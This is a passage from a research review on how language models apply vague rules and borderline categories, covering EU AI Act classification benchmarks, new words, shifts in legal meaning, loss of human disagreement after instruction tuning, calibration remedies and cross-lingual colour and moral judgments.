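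The reference answers are less certain than a single score suggests. The Act's prohibited practices include subliminal techniques, and one of the 339 systems shows "barely perceptible visual prompts" to sell subscription upgrades. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not clearly mark where "subliminal" begins. Making the prompts last slightly longer at each step would produce a sorites series, but the benchmark gives each system exactly one right class.

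Some AI systems arguably belong in two of the EU AI Act's risk classes. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes a web tool that guides people through the Act's classification and allows a system to be both high-risk and limited-risk. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could be both, because it affects hiring and talks to people directly. A language model that had to choose one class could give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong.

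People find the classification difficult too. When 78 employees of a large company used the tool, they had trouble interpreting the Act's legal definitions and scope, although explanations and practical examples helped. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists three risk levels instead of four, and notes that the criteria are often abstract and need further evaluation. None of these model tests reports how often independent experts agree, so we can't tell how much of the models' error is ordinary disagreement.

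Language models wrote the test cases in all three studies, presumably by recombining what they had learned about existing technology. The cases are therefore new descriptions of existing kinds of technology or, at best, new items of those kinds. Some are also worded much like the law. The description of one prohibited system, a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers without their conscious awareness, nearly paraphrases the ban on subliminal techniques. A model can classify such a system by matching words, which would not work for a product whose maker describes it in marketing language.

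### New words and new kinds

People often hear a new technology's name before they know what it does, and a model may be in the same position. The Korean test by Kim and colleagues measures how much this matters, using 4,271 words with estimated dates of first use. The dates let the researchers separate words first used before each model's cutoff from those first used after it. They asked 21 models to define words, given either alone or in one example sentence, and another model marked the answers.

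The 13 proprietary models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of the later words. With one example sentence, the figures rose to 51.7% and 31.2%. When the models only had to choose which of four words filled a blank in a sentence, they scored 91.1% and 83.3%. A model may thus be able to identify roughly where a new word belongs without being able to define it, and a rule usually depends on the word's meaning. Web search narrowed but did not close the gap between older and newer words.

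The cutoff doesn't explain all of the difficulty, because these models also failed on older words about two-thirds of the time. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words from 2020 to 2024 in *KoNeoBench* and also found low scores, although most of the models came out after many of the words did. Both tests may partly measure rarity, since a model may have seen a new word only a few times.

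Lee and colleagues also asked models to sort the words into 16 broad categories, such as politics, economy and health, which is closer to applying a rule. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 53% of the time with the word alone and 63% with an example sentence. The nine models averaged 37% and 51% respectively. The categories overlap, so some errors may be reasonable. For example, a new word for a tax on sugary drinks could belong under politics, economy or health. GPT-5.4 did better than the human comparison group at assigning technical terms to specialised fields.

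A new word can also name something old. The Korean word *hokangseu* combines "hotel" with the French *vacance* and means a holiday in a local hotel. If an employee claims a *hokangseu* as a travel expense, a model that doesn't know the word may judge the claim wrongly. Once the question explains the word, the claim is an ordinary one about a hotel stay, but even a full description of the delivery robot leaves open whether it is a vehicle.

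Both Korean tests leave out old words with new meanings because the new meanings are hard to date reliably. These words matter most when an old rule is applied to a new technology, since the rule's wording stays the same while people start to use it for new things. An earlier English test, *NEO-BENCH* (2024), included some, but they made up only 107 of the 1,005 words it took from Reddit.

None of these tests clearly involves a new kind of thing, so there is very little evidence about how models classify one. Success with new descriptions and new items of familiar kinds is a poor substitute for that evidence, because a model can succeed by following decisions people have already made. New kinds are also hard to test, because once a court or legislature has classified one, a test may only measure whether the model knows that decision.

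Researchers could avoid this by recording how models and people classify a new technology before anyone does so officially. They would then learn whether the models reproduce human disagreement.

### The meaning of a word when the law was passed

A correct answer about the law can become wrong when the law changes. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested eight systems, including two based on GPT-5.5, with 110 questions about the AI Act. They based the reference answers on the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. On 27 July, during testing, amendments entered into force that included a ban on "nudifiers", programs that make fake nude images of people. An assistant that searched the web in August could therefore have lost marks for applying the newer law.

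Stating the date in the question would largely solve that problem, because the earlier text still exists. It is harder when the text of a law stays the same and the meaning of its words changes. A court may want the meaning that a word had when the legislature passed the law, but a model learns from text written over many years. If text from period $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of the training examples of a phrase, and a share $q_t$ of those examples carry the newer meaning, then the newer meaning's overall share is

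$$\sum_t w_t q_t.$$

If a term's newer meaning accounts for 10% of its uses in old texts and 90% in recent ones, and recent texts supply 95% of the examples, then the newer meaning makes up 86% of the examples the model learned from. The model doesn't have to follow that average, because it may also have learned which meaning goes with which period. But it has few old examples to learn the older meaning from.

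The US Securities Act of 1933 counts an "investment contract" as a security. In 1946 the Supreme Court defined the term as an investment of money in a common enterprise, with an expectation of profits solely from the efforts of others. Guenther (2025) writes in *Cryptocurrencies, NFTs, and the Expanding Definition of "Investment Contract"* that the Court never defined "common enterprise", and that this requirement has been eroding for more than fifty years.

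In a hypothetical case, a company sells digital tokens that pay for a robot delivery service. Buyers can spend the tokens on deliveries, but most hope to resell them at a higher price after the company improves the service. They own their tokens individually and receive no share of the company's profits. They have invested money and expect to profit from other people's work, so the tokens' status as securities depends on whether there is a common enterprise.

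If the phrase "investment contract" originally required investors to share in the profits of a joint business, a crypto token that gives buyers no such share would not qualify. It would qualify if the phrase now requires only that buyers' gains depend on the issuing company's success. A model trained on years of recent arguments about crypto-assets may well classify the token as an investment contract, even if the user wanted the original meaning.

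An experimenter could find out which meaning a model uses by giving it the strict definition in one prompt, the loose definition in another, and only the instruction to apply the 1933 meaning in a third. If the model rejects the token under the strict definition but accepts it when told only the year, it is probably using something like the loose definition. Accepting the token would not by itself be a mistake, because a meaning fixed in 1933 can cover things nobody had thought of then. A historian would also have to establish that the strict meaning was the usual one in 1933, since the Court's definition came 13 years later.

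## Human disagreement and what training after pretraining does to it

A model that disagrees with the majority on a borderline case may be closer to the human response distribution than one that agrees. Suppose 60% of people call a bicycle a vehicle. If model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and model B gives it 0.45, only A agrees with the majority, but B is closer to the human split.

Total variation distance measures how far a model is from that distribution. If $P_i$ is the share of people who give answer $i$ and $Q_i$ is the model's probability for it, the distance is

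$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|.$$

Like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it runs from 0 (identical) to 1. With only two answers, it is the gap between the two figures for "yes". The table also gives each distribution's entropy, which for two answers is at most 1 bit.

| | Yes | No | Entropy | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 0.97 bits | – |
| Model A | 95% | 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.35 |
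| Model B | 45% | 55% | 0.99 bits | 0.15 |

Model A gives the majority's answer but is more than twice as far from the human distribution as model B, which gives the minority's answer. A researcher will therefore prefer model A when counting matches with the majority, but model B when measuring distance from the human distribution.

The majority's answer can also be hard to establish. If 60% of the public would say "yes", a panel of five will still have a majority for "no" about 32% of the time, and model B will then look right. With 100 people per item, the risk falls to about 2%. Most datasets have far fewer, but ChaosNLI has 100, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses it to test a method of training models to match the spread of people's answers.

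### What a probability of 0.95 stands for

Model A's 0.95 means only that the model will write "yes" 95% of the time at a temperature of 1. Researchers often interpret such a number in other ways, such as the share of people who would say "yes", the model's confidence that "yes" is correct, or the degree to which a bicycle is a vehicle. These can differ widely. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 100% confident in an answer that 60% of people chose. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the majority's answer, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, but it leaves out the 40% of people who answered differently.

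Different kinds of training also favour different probabilities. In pretraining, the penalty for each word is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If "yes" follows the bicycle question in 60% of the training texts, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has the lowest average penalty, 0.97 bits, compared with 1.04 for model B and 1.77 for model A.

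Suppose that post-training gives a model one point whenever its sampled answer agrees with a randomly chosen person. Model A averages 0.59 points and model B 0.49. A model that reproduced the 60/40 split would average 0.52, and the best strategy, always saying "yes", averages 0.60. Real post-training is more complicated, but the example shows how rewarding a model for agreeing with people can stop its answers from reflecting their disagreement. Even a base model's probabilities can't be read as survey results, because the people who write about bicycles are not a random sample of the public.

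### Base and instruction-tuned models

The loss of spread is easiest to see where arithmetic fixes the correct probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* had models complete a sentence about someone who reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. On such problems, instruction-tuned models had 0.50 bits less entropy on average than their base versions, a large drop given that the correct distributions averaged only 0.81 bits. The drop was 0.36 bits on similar word problems and 1.19 bits when the model had to pick a number at random from a range.

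The tuned models did not always concentrate on the more likely colour, either. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever colour came first in the sentence. A simple rule that assigned a 70% probability to the more numerous colour came closer to the correct probabilities than any tuned model.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, found the same pattern with facts about people. They gave models ten details about an American, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether the person's income was above or below $50,000. The base models' probabilities clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' were often close to 0 or 1. This happened even when tuning did not make a model better at telling high earners from low earners. Both versions of Llama 3 70B had an 86% chance of scoring a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner, but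 the base version was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average and the tuned version was overconfident by 22.

Some tuned models could still express the uncertainty when Cruz and colleagues asked them to write the probability as a number. GPT-4o mini's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies, fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while the tuned Llama's fell only from 0.27 to 0.25.

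*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) studied this gap between stating a distribution and answering in line with it. It also tested whether tuning caused the gap, by adding the weight changes from tuning to the base model in steps. Adding more of the change raised the probability of the model's most likely answer and moved its answers further from the target distribution.

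Unlike these tasks, several in *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) involve disagreement between people. Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, mostly of human answers. They measured Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Ross and colleagues did for judgments about homemade cats. The divergence averaged 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues write that tuning increased it on every task, but their results include one exception in 21 comparisons, Llama's predictions of random draws from an urn.

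The Number Game is the closest of the seven datasets to rule-following. People see numbers that fit an unstated rule and judge whether another number fits it too. Tuning raised the divergence from human judgments from 0.049 to 0.138 for Gemma and from 0.060 to 0.094 for Llama. These figures make the base models look slightly closer to people than they were, because only about half of their probability went to valid answers and the researchers rescaled that half before the comparison.

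Tuning also often made models worse at learning from examples of someone's judgments. When the prompt included a person's earlier answers or other samples from the same source, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models expectations too strong for a few examples to override. A council could have more trouble teaching a tuned model its own reading of "vehicle" by showing it past decisions.

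Tuning similarly narrows how models read ambiguous sentences. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), base models translated an ambiguous Chinese sentence in several ways, while most tuned models strongly favoured one reading. The size of the effect varies with the task. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that tuning often reduced uncertainty in the generated text by 60% to 80%, but by only about 5% for Qwen3-8B on mathematics.

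There are exceptions to the general trend. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that further training increased the entropy of some models that were already well calibrated. The most extreme case, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been instruction-tuned, so this result does not contradict the comparisons with base models. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) is harder to reconcile with those comparisons. It tested knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations, and the tuned version did at least as well as the base version in every model family. However, all the models did poorly, so there was little knowledge for tuning to remove.

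### Reasoning about how people will disagree

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, to teach models to reason at length. Ni and colleagues tested whether this training helps models predict disagreement. They used online posts and chatbot replies that several people had labelled, for example as hate speech or not. They compared DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Each model read the labelling guidelines and estimated the percentage of people who would apply the label.

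The reasoning models did badly on divisive items, where between a third and a half of the labellers disagreed with the majority. They came closer than the chat models to the true split in only 18% of matched comparisons. But in 70% of comparisons, the chat models came closer when they reasoned step by step than when they answered immediately. So reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, and Ni and colleagues suspect the cause is training on problems with a single correct answer.

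The 18% figure exaggerates the difference. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the reasoning models had a smaller average error on four of the five datasets than chat models that answered immediately, but a larger one on all five than chat models that reasoned step by step. With worked examples, the reasoning models did worse on four of the five than chat models that answered immediately.

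None of the three approaches predicted the split on divisive items well. The minority's share on these items was between a third and a half, so always predicting an even split would have been wrong by at most 17 percentage points. The chat and reasoning models did worse, with average errors of 19 to 29 points. Always predicting an even split would fail on ordinary items, though, because people mostly agree on them.

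On the divisive items, the percentage a model stated was closer to the human split than the split among ten sampled answers in 98% of comparisons. However, the sampling prompt asked for the label that people would most likely choose. A model that correctly predicted that 60% of people would say "yes" should therefore have answered "yes" all ten times, so the samples could not have shown the other 40%.

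Ni and colleagues also read the responses to 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 made different predictions. For 85% of these items, R1's response focused on the guidelines and took for granted that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's response discussed how people from different backgrounds might react.

### Cases that divide both people and models

Comparing several models may reveal disagreement that a single model would not show. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen models and the three researchers classified every text with the same codebook, a set of written rules for deciding, for example, whether a speech concerns fiscal policy. This task is close to applying a rule. The researchers did not discuss the hard cases with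 one another.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with one coder at a time and separated the texts by whether the other two coders agreed. In the seven studies where coders agreed most, the models matched the remaining coder on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when they didn't. With only two possible labels, the remaining coder's label is always the majority label when the other two disagree. The models therefore sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the texts that divided the coders, while guessing would do so on half.

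The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. If a share $p$ of the models gives one label, the chance that two models picked at random (with replacement) disagree is $2p(1-p)$. In the same seven studies, this chance averaged 0.075 when all three coders agreed and 0.250 when they split. But an 11-to-2 vote would give roughly 0.250, so the models still mostly agreed on the texts where the coders split.

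Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with a human label need not be a model's mistake, because the text may be ambiguous or the rule unclear. They tested this by rewriting one codebook to add clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders had written the new codebook and had already seen the texts, which probably helped them. But most of the recent models, which had neither advantage, also agreed better with the coders. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

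A single model's confidence is a weaker guide to human disagreement. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five people had judged to be cyberbullying. The same people also rated the comments' severity, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1% of them. The correlation between a model's confidence in its severity rating and human disagreement was only about 0.12 for classifiers trained on the task, −0.10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.15 for Qwen3.6-27B. The last two were not trained on the task.

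These results are compatible with Nakamura and colleagues' findings. People disagreed to some extent about almost every Instagram comment, so a model had few clear cases to tell apart from the rest. Votes across 13 models may also carry information that one model's probabilities lack.

### Restoring the spread

Sorensen and colleagues propose a remedy called Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on disagreement and other kinds of variation. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, preferences and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists many answers from the same person or process in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers. Since the next answer is uncertain, the model predicts best when the probability it gives each answer matches how often that answer occurs.

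The researchers tested the method on datasets they had kept out of training. The table shows Gemma's divergence from the target on three of them.

| Dataset | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Number Game | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.051 |
| Draws from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |

Across all three models and seven datasets, spectrum tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. The spectrum-tuned models also assigned over 90% of their probability to valid answers. However, their general abilities were closer to a base model's than to an instruction-tuned model's, and they often failed to follow specific requests such as "in five words".

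The training data seem to matter more than the format. When Sorensen and colleagues trained models with the same method on questions that test ability and knowledge, the average divergence was 0.111, worse than the base models' 0.083. Training on the same amount of spectrum data gave 0.086. This supports the suspicion that questions with one correct answer teach models to concentrate their probability.

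Bisharat and colleagues found a remedy that takes much less computation for their cyberbullying classifiers, which used DeBERTa, a small language model. They trained one version on the majority's rating of each comment and an otherwise identical version on the shares of people who chose each rating. The two predicted the majority's rating almost equally well, scoring 0.685 and 0.696 out of 1. But the second version's probabilities were closer to the distribution of human ratings, with an average total variation distance of 0.233, compared with 0.318 for the first. The researchers then adjusted the first version's probabilities without retraining it.

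| Version | Distance from people | Avoidable error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority ratings | 0.318 | 0% |
| Same, with temperature adjusted | 0.263 | 50% |
| Same, with 12 numbers fitted to human distributions | 0.233 | 67% |
| Trained on human distributions, then adjusted | 0.228 | 70% |

The last column uses a squared-error measure that allows for the noise from having only five raters, which no model could predict. Changing the temperature alone removed half of the avoidable error, and the researchers chose that temperature using only the majority ratings. The 12-number adjustment worked equally well when they fitted it to a single rating per comment, so a platform would not need five raters for each one.

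In the bicycle example, a temperature of about 7.3 turns model A's 95/5 into 60/40. No temperature will do the same for model B, because changing the temperature never moves a probability across 0.5. The same setting would also lower the "yes" probability for a clear case, such as a car, from 0.999 to 0.72. Bisharat and colleagues' models similarly gave probabilities that were too close to even for comments on which everyone agreed. Their probabilities fitted best for comments that split people three to two.

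The temperature adjustment removed 63% of the avoidable error on a dataset about irony but only 27% on one about abusive messages to chatbots. The 12-number adjustment removed no more than that on either dataset. All these experiments adjusted small classifiers, so they don't show that the same methods would restore disagreement in a large chat model. The developer of a large chat model also may not release its probabilities.

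Label smoothing is another common remedy for overconfidence. It trains a model to give the correct one of $K$ options a probability of $1-\beta+\beta/K$ instead of 1. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Smoothing reduced this overconfidence, but less so in the smaller versions of Llama 3.

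Label smoothing does little to capture disagreement because it sets the same target for every case. With two options and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that target is 95/5, whether people are unanimous or split 60/40. In Bisharat and colleagues' experiment, the distance from people was 0.319 with smoothing, no better than with ordinary training on majority ratings.

Matching a distribution also requires deciding whose judgments to count. In the irony dataset, men and women called almost the same share of items ironic (32% and 30%), but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of the items. A single pooled distribution can't show these differences, and training on it improved the fit to both groups without narrowing the gap between them.

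### Sharper answers or a different boundary

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can make a model more certain without changing the extension of a word like "vehicle" or "heap", measured here by the model's more likely answer in each case. In the earlier formula for heaps, training that raised the steepness from 4 to 8 would have the same effect as halving the temperature, and the flip would stay at 1,000 grains. Training that lowered the midpoint from $10^3$ to $10^{2.5}$ would change the extension, because the flip would move to about 316 grains and the model would count a pile of 500 as a heap.

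For words without a single scale, training can also reorder the cases. A model might at first give a bicycle a higher probability of being a vehicle than it gives a skateboard, and later give the skateboard the higher probability. Changing the steepness or midpoint of a curve would not produce this reversal.

Cruz and colleagues' results show signs of both sharpening and shifting. Llama 3 70B looks like a case of sharpening, since its probabilities became more extreme after tuning, but it ranked people as well as before and its accuracy hardly changed (from 70% to 69%). Mixtral 8x22B also ranked people as well as before, but its accuracy rose from 68% to 76%. Pure sharpening could not have raised its accuracy, because sharpening moves no probability across 0.5. Gemma 7B ranked people better after tuning, but the tuned version predicted a high income for everyone, so its accuracy was 37%.

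"Above $50,000" is precise, so these shifts are in guesses about income, not in the meaning of a word. In the insurance disputes, tuning changed the count of losses a model called covered by as much as 92 out of 138, which is closer to a change in which cases a term applies to. But that study tested each model on separate disputes rather than a gradual series, so it can't show where a boundary was before tuning.

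Bisharat and colleagues trained one classifier on majority ratings and another on distributions of ratings. The change in training did not affect the usual score, but even after the researchers adjusted both classifiers, their most likely ratings differed on 19% of comments. The two disagreed about whether a comment was severe in only 2% of cases, so most of the differences were between mild and moderate. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since training the same classifier twice can also produce different ratings on close cases.

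*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) trained models to predict human ratings of how people experience concepts through the senses and action. This training thoroughly reordered which concepts the models represented most and least like people do. Training on questions and answers mostly reinforced the base model's existing pattern. The form of training may therefore help determine whether a model's concepts change or only its answers.

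Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, trained two models to identify which of 28 Reddit forums a post came from. They then compared the distances between forums in the models' embeddings with the overlap in symptoms between the mental health conditions discussed there. Training made the distances correspond more closely to symptom overlap, especially for the finest categories, although the models were trained to predict only forum names, not symptoms. However, distances between embeddings don't show how a model would classify a borderline post when asked.

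Nobody seems to have traced a vague word's boundary along the same sorites series before and after post-training. Both versions of the model would have to see the same worked examples, since the examples alone could move the boundary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* added the effect of tuning in steps. Doing the same here would show whether the point where the model's answer flips moves gradually, jumps, or stays in place while the change from one answer to the other becomes sharper.

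### When to settle on one answer

A model should not concentrate on one answer when the task is to report what people think. A judge who asks a model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" needs to know if 40% of speakers would disagree with its answer. Researchers who use models in place of survey participants also need to know how much people disagree. In Nunes and colleagues' study, the models' ratings of rule violations varied less than people's, so they would have made opinion look more uniform than it was.

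A park attendant's task is different, because treating like cases alike requires settling on one answer. If a model drew its verdicts at random in the human proportions, two people arriving with identical bicycles would get different answers 48% of the time. If it drew them in model A's proportions, with 95% on one answer, this would still happen about one time in ten. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that everyone applies the guidelines in the same way, which predicted the labellers' behaviour poorly but is close to what the people who wrote the guidelines wanted from each labeller.

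But consistent verdicts can hide a badly written rule. If 100 parks each had their own attendant and the attendants divided as the public does, about 40 parks would admit bicycles. If all 100 used the same model, probably all or none of them would, and no council would see from the verdicts that its rule was unclear. Nakamura and colleagues' revised codebook suggests that some disagreement should prompt people to rewrite the rule, but they won't see that disagreement if a model confidently settles the case.

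A model could instead give one verdict and separately estimate how people's verdicts would split. Bisharat and colleagues recommend showing that estimate to human moderators, but did not test whether it improves the moderators' decisions. They did test whether knowing the true amount of disagreement would help a platform choose which comments to send to a person. When the platform sent 30% of comments for review, the model's decisions on the rest were 77.2% accurate with that knowledge and 77.0% without it. Because accuracy meant agreement with the majority, the test could not detect any benefit from having a person consider the minority's view.

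## The same case put in different languages

The human response distribution can also depend on language, because a word and its dictionary translation may not apply to the same things. Suppose a company tells its staff to wear blue shirts. Russian uses *siniy* for darker blues and *goluboy* for lighter ones. If the Russian version of the rule says *siniy*, a sky-blue shirt meets the English rule but not the Russian one. A model that gives both verdicts has applied each version correctly, though the translation may be wrong.

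*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 follows this division. In the study, 103 native English speakers and 51 native Russian speakers named 330 colours, choosing from 15 names. GPT-4 did the same task in both languages, but received each colour as a numerical code instead of a picture. The table shows how many colours were most often given each Russian name.

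| Russian name | Native speakers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| *Siniy* (blue) | 29 | 18 |
| *Goluboy* (light blue) | 26 | 33 |
| *Fioletovyy* (violet) | 32 | 27 |
| *Lilovyy* (lilac) | 18 | 20 |

GPT-4 used both Russian words for blue, so some difference between its English and Russian answers was correct. But GPT-4 gave another name to at least 11 of the colours that Russian speakers mostly called *siniy*. The Russian staff could accept a shirt in one of those shades that GPT-4 would say breaks the rule. Finding this error requires comparing GPT-4's Russian answers with Russian speakers' answers, not just with its own English ones.

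### Three reasons for a changed verdict

Consistency is easier to define for factual questions. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) defines it as giving the same answer in every language, and points out that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent. This definition doesn't work for the shirt rule, because an accurate model has to change its answer from one language to another.

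We can instead ask whether the model's verdicts change as much as people's do. Let $m_L(c)$ be the model's probability of saying that case $c$ breaks the rule in language $L$, and $h_L(c)$ the share of native speakers who say so. For English ($E$) and Russian ($R$), the mismatch is

$$D(c) = [m_R(c)-m_E(c)]-[h_R(c)-h_E(c)].$$

Suppose 5% of English speakers and 90% of Russian speakers say that the sky-blue shirt breaks the rule. A model with probabilities of 10% in English and 85% in Russian has a mismatch of −0.10. A model that stays at 5% in both languages looks stable but has a mismatch of −0.85. The mismatch is zero if a model is wrong by the same amount in the same direction in both languages, so we need to check each language separately.

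A verdict can change with the language for three reasons:

- The words have different extensions, as "blue" and *siniy* do.
- The words match, but the speakers judge the conduct differently. English and Russian speakers might disagree about whether a light-blue shirt is respectful at a funeral.
- The model makes an error in at least one language.

Native speakers' judgments of the same cases in each language would expose the errors. Separating the first two reasons takes more data, because native speakers of different languages usually differ in culture too. Researchers could ask bilingual people about the same shirt in both languages. If someone calls it blue but not *siniy*, the difference is in the words, since the person's culture hasn't changed. The distinction is less clear for words such as "respectful", because a cultural difference in what counts as respectful is also a difference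 in what the word applies to.

A study can also vary the culture and the language separately. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with human ratings of everyday behaviour in 90 societies. In one part, the researchers asked each model about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Only changes that follow the country named in the question, rather than the language, reflect what the model has learned about that country's norms.

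Sometimes a model's verdict only appears to change between languages. Huang and colleagues note that the Japanese *hai* ("yes") in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative, so counting "yes" answers literally can reverse a model's meaning. With legal questions, the correct conclusion may itself change, as when *CrossLex* (2026) pairs the same facts with the law of different jurisdictions. If someone asks in German about a landlord's duties, a model might reasonably apply German law, so a test of language's effect should name the country.

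### Colour terms

Colours are useful for testing what a word applies to because the same sample can be shown to speakers of any language. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 957 colours to six small models that accept images and let them answer freely in English and nine other languages. The six models had 22 colour names in common in Chinese, 21 in English and 13 in Spanish, but only six or seven each in French, Italian and Portuguese.

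Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the differences to uneven training data. That is plausible, since Spanish and Italian speakers hardly differ that much in how many colours they can name. But a single model with poor Italian can shorten the Italian list, so we can't infer much about the best model from the count. We also can't tell from it whether the models applied each name to the right colours.

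When asked for one-word answers in English, the models matched human names on 83% to 100% of 111 typical colours. On a full set of 330 colours, they matched two computer simulations of human naming on only 64% to 83%. Part of that drop is probably unavoidable, because people also disagree more about less typical colours.

This disagreement varies by color. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. The answers fell into the expected category 66% of the time for green, 46% for red and 39% for yellow, but only 20% for a strong yellow of medium brightness. A model that gave "yellow" a high probability for that shade would therefore overstate how often people call it yellow.

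These data can't provide a human baseline for each language. The researchers sorted the answers from all three languages into one list of categories, which hides differences between the languages' words. Only 56 of the 975 answers were in Kazakh, or about three per shade, and many of the people who answered in English presumably weren't native speakers.

*Everybody Likes to Sleep* (Kučerová and List, 2025) links 17 collections of picture names covering 30 languages. These collections are a good starting point for choosing everyday objects, but they record what people call a pictured object. Applying a rule about cups requires a different judgment, such as whether a mug without a handle still counts as a cup.

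### Moral judgments in several languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the moral judgments of 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two English collections of moral questions and one Chinese collection into the other languages. A fourth collection, UniMoral, has reference answers collected separately from speakers of each language.

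The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible answer and has a maximum of 1. English prompts did best on the English collections, as we would expect. On the Chinese collection, Russian prompts scored highest, at 0.51, closely followed by English, Chinese and Spanish. English prompts also did best on UniMoral.

| Language of question and reference answers | Weighted F1 |
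|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

These scores count against the idea that the models adopt local values when the language changes. If they did, their Hindi answers should match those of Hindi speakers about as well as their English answers match those of English speakers. Translation errors can't explain the gap, because UniMoral didn't need translation.

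The Hindi score is so low that it may not reflect moral judgment. If a question has two equally common answers, random guessing scores about 0.50, and giving the same answer every time scores 0.33. The models may have failed to do the task in Hindi, as some models did when they gave one verdict on every insurance dispute. For the same reason, Russian's narrow lead on the Chinese collection means little. The UniMoral scores also use different reference answers for each language, and people may have disagreed more in some languages, which would make the majority answer there harder to predict.

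The 2025 study of low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text, has a more basic problem, because it used the same reference answers in every language. In *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) translated 2,170 moral scenarios into Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. On the short scenarios, GPT-4 scored 96.5% in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese, while Llama-3-8B scored 88.3% and 65.2% respectively. If Vietnamese speakers would disagree with a reference answer, a model that correctly predicted their view would be marked wrong.

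Zhou and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B further on correctly labelled data in one language at a time. On the short scenarios, training in Indonesian raised its scores in the other four languages by an average of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for training in English. Its Vietnamese score rose from 65.2% to 81.4% after training in Indonesian but barely improved after training in English. This suggests that much of the original gap came from weak language ability, which training in a related setting could improve, but it doesn't show that Vietnamese speakers agree with the reference answers.

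They also conclude that wrong labels in a low-resource language do the most harm across languages, but their results for short scenarios don't support this. Wrong labels in Vietnamese lowered scores in the other languages by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 3.9 for wrong labels in English.

Newer models seem steadier, at least in widely used languages. Huang and colleagues compared eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. One model's scores for the same stories in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two models judging in the same language. On contested stories, which are closest to borderline cases, the figures fell to 0.70 and 0.62. Switching models therefore changed the judgments more than switching languages did, except on clear violations, where the correlations were 0.43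 between languages and 0.46 between models. Those correlations were low because the models condemned the stories in every language, which left little variation to correlate.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

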